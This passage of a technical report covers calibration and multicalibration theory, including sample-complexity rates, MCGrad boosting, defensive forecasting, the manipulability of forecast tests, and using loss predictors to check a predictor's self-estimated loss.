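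*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no method can improve on this rate if the number of groups can grow, even slowly, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The proof uses roughly $1/\varepsilon$ different descriptions with steadily increasing true probabilities. With a fairly small collection of groups, any multicalibrated predictor must get nearly all of these probabilities right. Estimating each one takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases with that description, so estimating them all takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ cases. If the number of groups is fixed, $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases are enough, because the groups divide the population into a fixed number of cells and the predictor can use the average for each cell. By the same measure of error, the original multicalibration algorithm from 2017 needed about $1/\varepsilon^7$ cases.

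Multiaccuracy combined with calibration over the whole population is a weaker requirement than multicalibration, but it is enough for many applications. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) found in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* that it takes less data than multicalibration, and that randomized predictors have an advantage over fixed ones for this requirement. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) studied a more demanding problem in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, where the forecast covers several linked statistics, such as the mean, variance and skewness of a patient's length of stay in hospital. Each statistic beyond the mean adds one to the exponent in the amount of data needed.

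| Requirement | Cases needed | Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies this by |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration over the whole population | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 |
| Calibration and multiaccuracy, randomized predictor | $1/\varepsilon^{5/2}$ | 5.7 |
| Calibration and multiaccuracy, fixed predictor | $1/\varepsilon^{8/3}$ | 6.3 |
| Multicalibration | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | 8 |
| Multicalibration for mean, variance and skewness | $1/\varepsilon^5$ | 32 |

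The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows how quickly the required number of cases grows, but not how many a project needs. The rates assume independent cases from the population in which people will use the predictor. After the first row, they also assume that the number of tests in the collection grows no faster than a power of $1/\varepsilon$. The rates don't measure computing time. For example, the method for fixed predictors in the third row may take exponentially long.

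### Boosting in practice

Practitioners rarely have a list of groups to check. The method in *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It uses *gradient boosting*, which improves a predictor by adding many small decision trees. Each tree sorts cases into leaves by their features and adjusts the forecasts in each leaf, so a leaf acts much like a group that the algorithm has found.

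The current forecast is one of the features, so a tree can find errors in groups such as people over 60 with forecasts between 0.7 and 0.8. But the adjustments change the forecasts, so the corrected predictor may have new errors among the cases that now share a forecast. MCGrad therefore runs another round of boosting with the new forecasts as a feature, then repeats the process.

MCGrad stops when another round would increase the loss on the validation cases. If even the first round would do so, it returns the original predictor. A leaf might contain 100 cases with a forecast of 0.001 and no events, which is no reason to lower the forecast to zero. To avoid such changes to forecasts near 0 or 1, MCGrad requires the sum of $p(1-p)$ over the cases in a leaf to reach a minimum. By this measure, 1,000 cases with a forecast of 0.001 count about as much as four with a forecast of 0.5.

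Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make over a million predictions per second. In live comparisons on 27 models, it did significantly better than Platt scaling, a standard method that recalibrates forecasts without looking at groups, on 24. Across more than 120 models on another Meta platform, it reduced expected calibration error for 86% and log loss, another proper loss, for 89%. The validation check evidently doesn't guarantee that forecasts will improve on new data, but they seem to most of the time.

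Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* that methods of this kind converge on their training data. After $T$ rounds, the multicalibration error in the best round so far is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, the same rate as for the simple repair algorithm. The proof assumes that each round finds nearly the best available combination of trees and that the loss stays sufficiently curved. The second assumption can fail for log loss if the trees perfectly separate the events from the non-events.

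For squared loss, the changes from round to round shrink geometrically if the trees' adjustments vary smoothly enough with the forecast. Ordinary decision trees don't meet this condition because they split cases abruptly, but in experiments on five datasets the changes still often shrank at a nearly geometric rate.

The guarantee for new cases is much weaker. With $n$ training cases and $M$ possible trees or other simple rules, Haimovich and colleagues bound the error by roughly $(M/n)^{1/6}$, if the number of rounds grows like $(n/M)^{1/3}$. Halving this bound takes 64 times as many cases, compared with 8 times for the best possible method, though they don't claim the bound is tight. The bound also requires rules that vary smoothly with the forecast, and an initial predictor that wasn't trained on the same cases.

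In their experiments, the error on training cases kept falling, but the error on new cases usually fell at first and then rose, by up to about a third on the smaller datasets. With the standard version of the algorithm, the three datasets of at most 2,000 cases reached their lowest error on new cases within two rounds, and the two with more than 20,000 cases took about six rounds.

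## Passing without knowledge of the process

The repairs in the previous section bring a predictor closer to the true probabilities because the cases keep coming from one population. Many forecasters can't count on that. The weather, for example, may follow different laws from one month to the next. But a forecaster who announces a chance of rain each evening sees the next day's weather before forecasting again. With this feedback, the forecaster can pass calibration tests, and much stricter ones, without knowing anything about how the weather works.

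### Calibration on any sequence

No fixed rule for turning past outcomes into the next forecast is calibrated on every sequence. An opponent who knows the rule and controls the weather can make its forecasts miscalibrated by making it rain on every day with a forecast below 50% and on no other day. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018) credits this example to Dawid, and *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits a similar argument to Oakes.

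Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra discovered that a forecaster can avoid being defeated by the opponent by randomizing. For example, the forecaster might announce 40% or 50% with equal probability. The opponent may know these probabilities but has to choose the weather before seeing which forecast comes up. Foster and Vohra proved that some forecaster of this kind is almost certain to be calibrated in the long run, whatever the opponent does. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that journals repeatedly rejected their paper because the result "cannot be true". It appeared in 1998, seven years after the first version.

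Hart's own proof is short. He first assumes that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, which may involve coin flips. The forecaster therefore knows each day's chance of rain and can announce it, rounded to the nearest of $N$ evenly spaced values. Over $T$ days, rounding adds at most $1/(2N)$ to the expected calibration error, and chance adds at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{N/T}$. When $T = N^3$, both bounds equal $1/(2N)$, so the expected error is at most $1/N$. With $N = 10$, for example, it is at most 0.1 after 1,000 days.

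Hart uses John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* to remove the assumption that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy. The theorem covers games in which two players each have finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random. If one player has a good reply to each random strategy of the other, then that player also has a single random strategy that is good against all of them. This kind of inference is invalid in general, since every child has a mother but nobody is the mother of all children. Because it holds for these games, the forecaster has a way of randomizing that keeps the average calibration error at or below 0.1 after 1,000 days against every opponent.

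### Cancelling past errors

The minimax theorem proves that such a strategy exists but doesn't construct it. *Defensive forecasting*, which Vovk and colleagues first published in 2005, constructs one explicitly. Perdomo and Recht's *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) introduces the method with a simple case.

Suppose the only distinguisher is "it happened". The forecaster keeps a running total of the errors $y - p$. If the total is positive, the event has happened more often than the forecasts implied, so the next forecast is 1. Otherwise it is 0. Here are ten rounds with an invented sequence of outcomes:

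| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total before the round | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forecast | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total after the round | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The forecasts and the outcomes both add up to 6, so the distinguisher has no advantage. With any other outcomes, the two sums would still differ by at most 1 after every round, so the advantage after $T$ rounds would be at most $1/T$. But after the first round, the forecaster just repeats the previous outcome. Six of the ten forecasts are completely wrong, which gives an average squared loss of 0.6. Forecasting 50% every time would have given an average squared loss of 0.25.

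The trick also works for groups. In the running example, the event happens in 80% of kind A cases and 20% of kind B cases. A forecaster who keeps a separate total for each kind will repeat the last outcome of the same kind. The average forecast soon matches the average outcome within each kind, so the forecaster is multiaccurate. If the cases arrive in random order, the squared loss is about 0.32, which is twice that of forecaster 2 and higher than the loss from forecasting 50% for every case.

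A distinguisher that sees the forecasts would catch this forecaster, because the event happens in 80% of the A cases whether the forecast was 0 or 1. Passing stricter tests takes a more general rule. Let $w_1, \dots, w_K$ be weight functions that may depend on the case and the forecast, with values between −1 and 1. For each one, the forecaster keeps a total $G_j$ of the past values of $w_j(x,p)(y-p)$. When a new case $x$ arrives, the forecaster considers

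$$S(p) = \sum_{j} G_j\, w_j(x, p)$$

as a function of the possible forecast $p$. If $S(1)$ is zero or more, the forecast is 1. If not, and $S(0)$ is zero or less, the forecast is 0. Otherwise $S$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so if the weights change continuously with the forecast, $S$ is zero somewhere in between, and the forecaster announces that value.

In all three cases, $(y-p)\,S(p)$ is at most zero for both possible outcomes. Now add up the squares of the totals after the round:

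$$\sum_j \big(G_j + w_j (y-p)\big)^2 = \sum_j G_j^2 + 2(y-p)\,S(p) + \sum_j w_j^2 (y-p)^2.$$

The middle term can't be positive, and the last is at most $K$. After $T$ rounds, the sum of squares is therefore at most $KT$, so no advantage exceeds $\sqrt{K/T}$. With 100 weight functions, 40,000 rounds are enough for a tolerance of 0.05. The proof makes no assumption about where the outcomes come from. As Perdomo and Recht describe it, one can look back and treat the outcomes as coin flips with the probabilities that the forecaster announced.

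Vovk and colleagues describe the same rule as a defence against a gambler like those in the section on finite records. The gambler announces how much to stake at each possible forecast, and the forecaster then picks a forecast that keeps the gambler's wealth from growing. The forecaster picks one at which the stake is zero or, if the gambler would bet on the event at every forecast, says 1, so that the bet can't win anything.

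Defensive forecasts are sometimes more sensible than those in the table. Vovk and colleagues applied a version designed for calibration to 1,000 simulated coin flips, and its forecasts nearly matched those of a standard rule that forecasts roughly the share of 1s so far. When they then added 1,000 zeros, the defensive forecasts dropped fairly quickly.

A rule without randomness can succeed against the opponent who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50% because the weight functions are continuous. The defensive forecasts approach 50%. It still rains on exactly the days when they are slightly below, but no weight function in the class changes sharply enough to separate those days from the days when the forecast is at or just above 50%. The rule's smooth calibration error therefore shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026)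 proves that no forecaster can guarantee a faster rate, even by randomizing. For ordinary calibration, a little random rounding is enough. For example, a forecast of 0.72 becomes 0.7 with probability 0.8 and 0.8 with probability 0.2.

Perdomo and Recht also give a case in which the forecaster doesn't need to look at the outcomes. Suppose a shop wants a daily forecast that sales will stay at or below on 70% of days. A forecaster can name an impossibly high figure on seven days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the other three. Sales will then be at or below the forecast on exactly 70% of days.

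### Every test that correct forecasts pass

The minimax argument uses only one fact about calibration, that a forecaster who knows the process does well. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, realized that the argument therefore applies to far more than calibration.

Here a *test* is any rule that takes a record of $n$ forecasts and outcomes and returns "pass" or "fail". A test *passes the truth* with probability $1-\varepsilon$ if a forecaster who announces the correct probabilities each day passes with at least that probability, whatever the process. Sandroni proved that for every test with this property, some randomizing forecaster who knows nothing about the process passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on every sequence of outcomes.

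The proof treats the test as a game in which the forecaster tries to pass and an opponent chooses the outcomes. A random strategy for the opponent is a process. If the forecaster knew the process, announcing its probabilities would pass with probability $1-\varepsilon$, because the test passes the true probabilities that often. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every random strategy, and a minimax theorem (Sandroni uses Ky Fan's version) shows that one forecasting strategy works against all the opponent's strategies. Economists call a test *manipulable* if a forecaster who doesn't know the process can be nearly sure of passing it in this way.

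Tests with no fixed deadline can also be manipulated. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that a test that can reject at any time is still manipulable if each rejection uses only the outcomes and forecasts up to that day. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) lets the verdict depend on the entire infinite record and proves that the test is manipulable if it is a *Borel* function, a condition that covers practically any test anyone would write down. The axiom of choice implies that non-manipulable tests exist outside this class, but nobody could run them.

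All these forecasters know which test they will face, but a forecaster can sometimes pass without knowing this. Shmaya describes a result by Ehud Lehrer in which an inspector draws one test at random from a large family of calibration tests. A forecaster who knows only the probabilities of the draw can still use a single rule that passes with probability 1. A defensive forecaster likewise doesn't need to know which weight function the tester will use, as long as it is one of the $K$ the forecaster prepared for.

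### Tests and distinguishers

Dwork and colleagues point out that the literature on pseudorandomness uses "test" and "distinguisher" interchangeably, but that forecasting requires separate terms. Unlike a distinguisher, a test has a right answer, because correct forecasts must pass it.

Suppose a distinguisher outputs 1 if it rained on an even number of days in a month. If the correct forecast is 50% every day, it outputs 1 for half of all months, real or simulated. If we used it as a test and counted 1 as a pass, a perfect forecaster would fail half the time, so Sandroni's theorem wouldn't apply.

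But measuring a distinguisher's advantage on a long enough record does give a test, because correct forecasts will keep the advantage within the tolerance with high probability. Correct forecasts will also, with high probability, pass a test that requires every distinguisher in a finite class to fail. When outcomes arrive between forecasts, this test is manipulable, meaning that a forecaster can pass it without knowing the process. Defensive forecasting shows that doing so can take little computation.

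### Using forecasts for events not yet reached

A tester can get around the theorems in several ways, each with a drawback. One is to require a complete theory before the first outcome, with a forecast for every day after every possible history, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the chance of rain on the day after is 80%". The tester can then calculate the probability of any long sequence under the theory, and use this to decide in advance which sequences will count against it.

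Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg first proved, assuming the continuum hypothesis, that such a test can be non-manipulable. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs one without that assumption. The test passes the true theory with probability 1, and however a forecaster randomizes over theories, they will fail on some sequences.

Requiring a complete theory doesn't by itself exclude a defensive forecasting rule, because such a rule also gives a forecast after every history. The test also has to use the forecasts for histories that didn't happen, which weather services and election forecasters don't normally publish.

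Even a non-manipulable test may take extremely long to reject a forecaster who doesn't know the process. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) proved in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* that, under any test that passes the true probabilities, such a forecaster can choose any number of days in advance and be nearly sure of not being rejected within that time.

### Restricting the possible processes

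The theorems require a test that passes the true theory for every conceivable process. Scientists usually assume more about the process. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) studies a tester who knows that the process belongs to some set and rejects any forecaster whose theory lies outside that set.

Suppose everyone agrees that days are independent and all have the same chance of rain, but only an expert knows that chance. The forecaster must name it before the first day. The tester compares this forecast with those of an imaginary rival, who starts by treating every chance between 0 and 1 as equally plausible and updates after each day. The forecaster passes if their forecast gave the observed record a higher probability than the rival's did. If it rains on 700 of 1,000 days, only a forecaster who named a chance between about 66% and 74% passes. A real expert passes about 99% of the time.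 Whatever method a guesser uses, there are true chances of rain for which they pass at most about 8% of the time.

Pomatto proves that such a test exists exactly when one can invent a rival whose forecasts differ greatly from those of every process in the set. In the example, the rival's forecast changes with each outcome, while every permitted process keeps the chance fixed. He also shows that comparisons with such a rival are the hardest tests to manipulate, for a given number of outcomes and risk of failing a real expert.

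Without a restriction, a forecaster can easily win a comparison with a rival. Suppose the rival forecasts 50% on each of ten days, which makes all 1,024 possible sequences equally likely. The forecaster picks one sequence at random, gives it probability zero and raises each of the others to 1/1,023. The observed sequence is then more probable under the forecaster's theory than under the rival's, unless it is the one the forecaster picked.

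A restriction on the possible processes may be wrong, in which case the tester rejects the real expert immediately. It may also make the expert less useful. Olszewski and Sandroni note that a tester who knows that rain is independent from day to day and equally likely each day can estimate its chance from the record without any expert. Not every restriction has this effect. They show that it can be enough to exclude all processes close to one particular theory, which leaves far too many for the tester to learn the right one from data.

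Restricting the possible processes doesn't always let the tester reject uninformed forecasters by a fixed deadline. A process is *exchangeable* if the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability, as when someone picks a chance of rain at random and then uses it every day. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that uninformed forecasters can postpone rejection for as long as they choose with exchangeable processes too. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) gives a non-manipulable test for these processes that uses only the daily forecasts and outcomes. The two results are compatible because the test has no fixed deadline.

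### Limiting the forecaster's computing power

The minimax theorem doesn't limit how much computation the forecaster's strategy takes. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, use this to build tests that a forecaster who doesn't know the process can't feasibly pass on every sequence.

In one test, the tester reads the outcomes as binary digits encoding a number followed by other numbers. If the later numbers are the prime factors of the first, the tester checks the probability the forecasts gave them after the first number was known. The forecaster fails if that probability was below $\varepsilon$ and passes in every other case.

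A forecaster who knows the process rarely fails, because failure requires an event that had a probability below $\varepsilon$. A forecaster who doesn't know the process but wants to pass on every sequence must give every number's correct factors a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. Anyone could then factor a number by giving it to the forecaster and drawing about $1/\varepsilon$ simulated outcomes. Computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm on an ordinary computer can factor large numbers. The test itself is fast, because it is easy to multiply the factors and check that they are prime. Fortnow and Vohra use the same idea to build a test that is even harder to pass on every sequence.

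Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, proved a theorem that seems to contradict this. If Nature runs in polynomial time, an uninformed forecaster who also runs in polynomial time can pass every polynomial-time test that informed forecasters pass.

The main difference is which sequences the forecaster must handle. Fortnow and Vohra require it to pass on every sequence, including one that gives the factors of a number nobody can factor. A Nature that quickly computes each outcome from the earlier ones can't produce such a sequence on demand, because it would have to factor the number itself.

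Nature could secretly choose two large primes, announce their product and then reveal the primes, all in polynomial time. If factoring is hard, an uninformed forecaster would fail the factoring test on this sequence, so the theorem by Chung and colleagues can't cover this case. It has to exclude either a Nature with secrets or informed forecasters who do more than polynomial-time computation. If it excludes those forecasters, the factoring test no longer counts as one that informed forecasters pass.

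The positive result is of little practical use. Real weather doesn't produce lists of prime factors, so a forecaster who knows nothing about the process would pass the factoring test every day. Computational limits don't stop such a forecaster from passing the usual outcome indistinguishability tests either, because defensive forecasting only requires updating $K$ totals and searching for one number in each round.

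### Experts who can find things out

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, redefine an expert as someone who knows how to get more information, though they may begin with no better probabilities than anyone else. The tester offers a contract and observes who accepts it, instead of judging a forecasting record.

Under the contract, the forecaster receives a fixed fee, names the outcome that seems least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens. Suppose a treatment will either succeed or fail, and its chance of success is 3/4 under one theory and 1/4 under another. An expert can run a pilot study that indicates the correct theory three times out of four. The fee is $35, the penalty is $80, and the study costs $3.

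Someone who finds both theories equally plausible and can't run the study pays the penalty with probability 1/2. They expect to lose $5 and should refuse. An expert with the same opinion runs the study, names the outcome that its result makes less likely, and pays the penalty with probability 3/8. The expert expects to gain $35 − $30 − $3 = $2 and should accept.

The contract doesn't deter everyone who lacks expertise. A charlatan who is certain that one theory is correct expects to pay the penalty only a quarter of the time, so he expects to gain $15. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can attract every expert and also deter all charlatans, whatever the charlatans believe. Their construction also assumes that people care only about average payoffs and that the tester can set the penalty as high as necessary.

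### Is the guarantee still worth having?

The economists consider manipulability a defect because they want a test that identifies people who know something. Perdomo and Recht reply that a guarantee about forecasts is valuable however the forecaster obtained it. A defensive forecaster's record satisfies the chosen tests on every sequence, and the guarantee still holds if the process changes, as long as outcomes keep arriving. They argue that good prediction is "merely a matter of diligent bookkeeping" once people have settled on how to judge forecasts.

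This seems right for someone who acts on a long series of forecasts and cares about the average result. It is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether to trust tomorrow's forecast, or whether to hire the forecaster for a job without feedback. Perdomo and Recht stress that the forecasts are only as good as the baseline in the guarantee. If the baseline is the best constant forecast and every constant forecast is poor, the guarantee is worth little.

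Farina and Perdomo extended defensive forecasting to generative models in 2026. In one of their examples, the method predicts a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every token in the vocabulary before seeing the real one. The tests can use any weighted combination of a fixed set of features of the preceding text. Real and simulated tokens become indistinguishable to these tests at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, no matter who wrote the text. The guarantee requires the method to see each real token before predicting the next, so it doesn't cover a model that continues a text on its own.

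The method doesn't guarantee that the model resembles the true process. In the rainfall example from the section on how the test works, the joint forecast for the 50 states puts all its probability on 51 rainfall patterns. It passes because the tests use only averages and the products of two states' rainfall. A distinguisher that checked whether the day's rainfall matched one of the 51 patterns would immediately tell the forecast from the true process.

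### Why a frozen predictor can't use the trick

Most of this report concerns predictors fixed before the outcomes arrive. Such a predictor can't cancel its errors because it receives no feedback about them.

Suppose an opponent flips a coin to decide whether the event will always happen or never happen. A forecaster who gets feedback learns which after one outcome. A frozen predictor that predicts $p$ is off by $p$ if the event never happens and by $1-p$ if it always does, so its average error is 0.5. Randomizing the prediction doesn't change this average. The minimax argument therefore fails, because it requires a frozen predictor that does well against this opponent, and none exists.

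A frozen predictor can still pass by luck or because the tests are weak. But if it passes demanding tests on many fresh cases, its developers must have had some information about the population. That information need not go beyond what the tests check. Forecaster 2, for example, needed only the average for each kind.

Developers can use defensive forecasting to acquire that information. Perdomo and Recht run the method on a record of past cases and then choose at random among the rules it produced across all rounds, much as Noarov and Roth do. The resulting predictor is guaranteed to be nearly as good on new cases as the defensive forecaster was on the record, but only if the past and new cases are independent draws from the same population.

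A tester should therefore ask which outcomes the forecaster had seen before each forecast. If all 200 forecasts are due before the first outcome is known, the forecaster can't use any of the outcomes to adjust the forecasts. If the outcomes arrive one by one between forecasts, the same 200 forecasts could come from someone who chose each one to keep the forecast total close to the outcome total.

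### What a proper loss adds

A proper loss can expose some forecasters who pass by balancing totals. The forecaster in the ten-round table passed with a squared loss of 0.6, while a constant forecast of 50% would have had a loss of 0.25. If the outcomes are fair coin flips, and so truly unpredictable, every forecast has an expected squared loss of at least 0.25, however the forecaster uses the past.

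A forecaster can have a low loss without skill if the sequence is easy to predict. In a desert, a forecaster who always gives a 0% chance of rain has a very low loss. To judge skill, the tester has to compare the forecaster's loss with that of a simple rule on the same days.

Even a forecaster who does well in a comparison may be relying on other people's knowledge. Perdomo and Recht describe a defensive method for someone who sees the forecasts of $N$ experts each day. Over $T$ days, its average squared loss exceeds the best expert's by at most $\ln N/(2T)$, which is less than 0.0004 for 1,000 experts and 10,000 days.

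A forecaster can also do better than the person they copy. *Calibeating* (2022) proves that someone who sees a rival's forecasts can be calibrated and also beat the rival's squared loss by nearly all of the rival's squared calibration error. For example, forecaster 3, who says 95% and 5%, has a squared loss of 0.1825, of which 0.0225 is calibration error. A forecaster who sees only these forecasts and the past outcomes can get close to 0.16, the loss of forecaster 2.

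## What a pass says about the predictor's own error

Measuring a predictor's loss requires outcomes, which may not be known for years. But we can use the forecasts alone to compute the *self-estimated loss*, which is the expected loss if the predictor's probabilities are true. For squared loss, a forecast of $p$ has a self-estimated loss of $p(1-p)$. For example, if a doctor correctly gives an event an 80% chance, the squared loss will be 0.04 with probability 0.8 and 0.64 with probability 0.2, which averages 0.16.

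Anyone can compute a predictor's self-estimated loss for new cases, or for a loss that the developers never considered, but the estimate may be badly wrong. A predictor that outputs only 0 or 1 has a self-estimated loss of zero, however often its predictions are wrong.

### Checking the self-estimate

One distinguisher is enough to check the average. Let $\ell(y,p)$ be any proper loss and let $H(p)$ be its self-estimate, which statisticians call the loss's entropy function. Since $y$ is 0 or 1,

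$$\ell(y,p) = \ell(0,p) + y\,\big[\ell(1,p) - \ell(0,p)\big].$$

Simulated outcomes average to $p$, so $H(p)$ is the same expression with $p$ in place of $y$. Subtracting gives

$$\ell(y,p) - H(p) = (y-p)\,\big[\ell(1,p) - \ell(0,p)\big].$$

For a proper loss, the bracket is the slope of $H$ at $p$. To see why, fix the announcement $p$ and let the true chance $q$ vary. The expected loss is then a straight line in $q$, and its slope is the bracket. The line meets $H$ at $q = p$ and never goes below it, because no announcement does better than the honest one. It is therefore the tangent to $H$ at $p$, and

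$$\ell(y,p) - H(p) = (y-p)\,H'(p).$$

Averaged over cases, the right-hand side is the advantage of a distinguisher with weight $H'(p(x))$, which needs only the forecast and the outcome. If a predictor passes against this distinguisher at tolerance $\varepsilon$, its average loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its self-estimate.

For squared loss the weight is $1 - 2p$. It is negative for forecasts above 50% and positive for forecasts below, so the distinguisher is good at catching forecasts that are too extreme. Here are the results for the three forecasters from the running example:

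| Forecaster | Self-estimated loss | Actual loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always 50%) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 (80% and 20%) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 3 (95% and 5%) | 0.0475 | 0.1825 | 0.135 |

Someone who trusted forecaster 3 would expect about a quarter of the loss that they actually get.

Forecaster 1 fails the test that uses the kind of case, but its self-estimate is exactly right. The weight $1-2p$ is zero at 50%, because a forecast of 50% has a squared loss of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The self-estimate would still be right if the event never happened. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, call such points blind spots and suggest checking a predictor with several losses whose blind spots differ.

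For example, we can add 0.6 to the squared loss whenever the event happens. The forecast doesn't affect this added amount, so the loss is still proper, but its blind spot moves from 50% to 80%. If a predictor always forecasts 50% and the event happens 70% of the time, its self-estimate under the new loss is 0.55, but its actual average loss is 0.67.

Even away from the blind spot, a correct average can hide errors that cancel. In this invented example, each forecast applies to half the cases:

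| Forecast | Share in which the event happened | Self-estimated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Average | | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The predictor's estimate of its own loss is right on average, but its actual losses are highest where that estimate is lowest. A user who relied on the estimate to decide which forecasts to double-check would choose the half with the lower losses.

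### Predicting the loss on each case

A *loss predictor* is a second model that estimates the first model's loss on each case. Developers train it by ordinary regression on past cases and measure its quality by the average squared difference between its estimates and the actual losses. Gollakota and colleagues ask when a loss predictor can do better than the self-estimate, which needs no training. The loss predictor's *gain* is how much lower its average squared error is than the self-estimate's.

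They distinguish loss predictors by what they can use:

- *Prediction-only* loss predictors see just the forecast. The self-estimate is one of these.
- *Input-aware* loss predictors also see the case's description.
- *Representation-aware* loss predictors also see some further encoding of the case. It may be internal, such as the numbers in the last layers of the network that made the forecast. It may also be external, such as another model's encoding or a human expert's notes.

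Each kind of loss predictor corresponds to a version of the calibration test. A prediction-only loss predictor can achieve a gain only if the forecasts are miscalibrated, and an input-aware one only if they violate multicalibration. For representation-aware loss predictors, the matching test lets distinguishers use the same encoding. When the encoding is internal, this test resembles code access, except that distinguishers can't query the predictor on other cases.

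The proof is short. Let $f$ be the loss predictor's estimate and let $\delta = f - H(p)$ be its departure from the self-estimate. The self-estimate's error on a case is $H'(p)(y-p)$, as derived above. Expanding the squares gives

$$\text{gain} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,H'(p)\,(y-p)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\delta^2\big].$$

The first average is the advantage of a distinguisher with weight $\delta H'(p)$. Since the last term can only reduce the gain, this advantage is at least half the gain. Conversely, if the weight $\delta H'(p)$ has an advantage of $\beta$ for some $\delta$ between −1 and 1, then adding $\beta\delta$ to the self-estimate gives a gain of at least $\beta^2$, by the same calculation we used for the reduction in squared loss from repairs.

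For a class $F$ of loss predictors, let $M$ be the largest advantage, ignoring sign, among the weights $(f - H(p))H'(p)$ with $f$ in $F$. Gollakota and colleagues' theorem is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max_{f \in F}\,\text{gain}(f) \;\le\; M \;\le\; \sqrt{\max_{f \in F'}\,\text{gain}(f)},$$

where $F'$ also contains combinations of each $f$ with the self-estimate.

In the example with forecasts of 0.9 and 0.7, a loss predictor that estimates 0.17 and 0.13 has a gain of 0.0064. The corresponding weight is −0.064 at 0.9, where the forecast is too high, and 0.032 at 0.7, where it is too low, so a developer can use the weight's sign to choose the direction of each correction.

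Forecaster 1's squared loss is always 0.25, so no loss predictor can improve on its self-estimate. The factor $H'(p)$ explains this result. With the fixed penalty of 0.6 added, a loss predictor that sees the kind can estimate 0.73 for kind A and 0.37 for kind B, while the self-estimate is 0.55 for both. The loss predictor's gain is 0.0324.

The two sides of the theorem are far apart when errors are small. An advantage of 0.05 guarantees a gain of only 0.0025, which could be hard to detect on a short record. A gain on fresh cases is therefore evidence of an error in the forecasts, but an auditor who finds no gain may have missed a moderate error.

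### Experiments on loss prediction

Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection on two public tabular datasets, one about credit card default and the other about a bank's marketing campaign. They measured calibration error in 13 subgroups of the first and 15 of the second, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender, and used the worst subgroup's error to measure multicalibration error.

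They trained predictors from six model families: naive Bayes, support vector machines, decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks. For each predictor, they then trained four input-aware loss predictors on its squared loss, using a decision tree, boosted trees, support vector regression and a neural network.

The gain rose with the worst subgroup's calibration error, across base models and loss predictors. Gollakota and colleagues also looked at each subgroup separately, using only the neural network as loss predictor. For the three poorly calibrated families (naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees), the gain was larger in subgroups with larger calibration errors. For the other three families, the gain was negligible even within subgroups.

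The theorem doesn't guarantee this pattern, because it concerns weights built from the loss predictors, while the experiments used a standard calibration measure on a fixed list of groups. The results are therefore useful evidence that the connection also holds for the kind of audit people run in practice. That evidence is limited, though, because it comes from two datasets of a similar type, and the main comparison has only six base predictors per dataset.

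This method is practical because it requires no special software. An auditor can choose a proper loss, train any good regression model to predict it, and check on fresh cases whether the model predicts the loss better than $H(p)$ does.

### Adding a confidence head

Some neural networks have one output, or head, that makes the prediction and another that estimates how wrong the prediction will be. If a classifier already gives probabilities, the theorem implies that either the second head adds little to the error estimate those probabilities provide, or its estimates reveal an error in the forecasts that the developers could repair.

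The developers should want the first situation by the end of training. Gollakota and colleagues compare this to training an image generator against a second model built to detect its fakes. The second model is useful during training because it exposes faults, but if it can still detect the fakes at the end, the generator isn't good enough. A loss head may help in the same way, even if it adds nothing once training is complete.

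There are good reasons to keep a separate error estimator in some systems. Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in images, also estimates how well each outline overlaps with the correct one. An outline isn't a probability forecast, so there may be no way to estimate its error from the outline alone.

A loss predictor can also beat a model's self-estimate by using information the model lacks. Suppose a hospital buys a model that screens X-rays, trained on images from many other hospitals. The local staff may also have the patient's history and a doctor's observations. Even a simple loss predictor that uses these could beat the model's self-estimate, although the model is multicalibrated for very complicated functions of the X-ray. The hospital would usually do better to use the extra information to improve the forecasts themselves.

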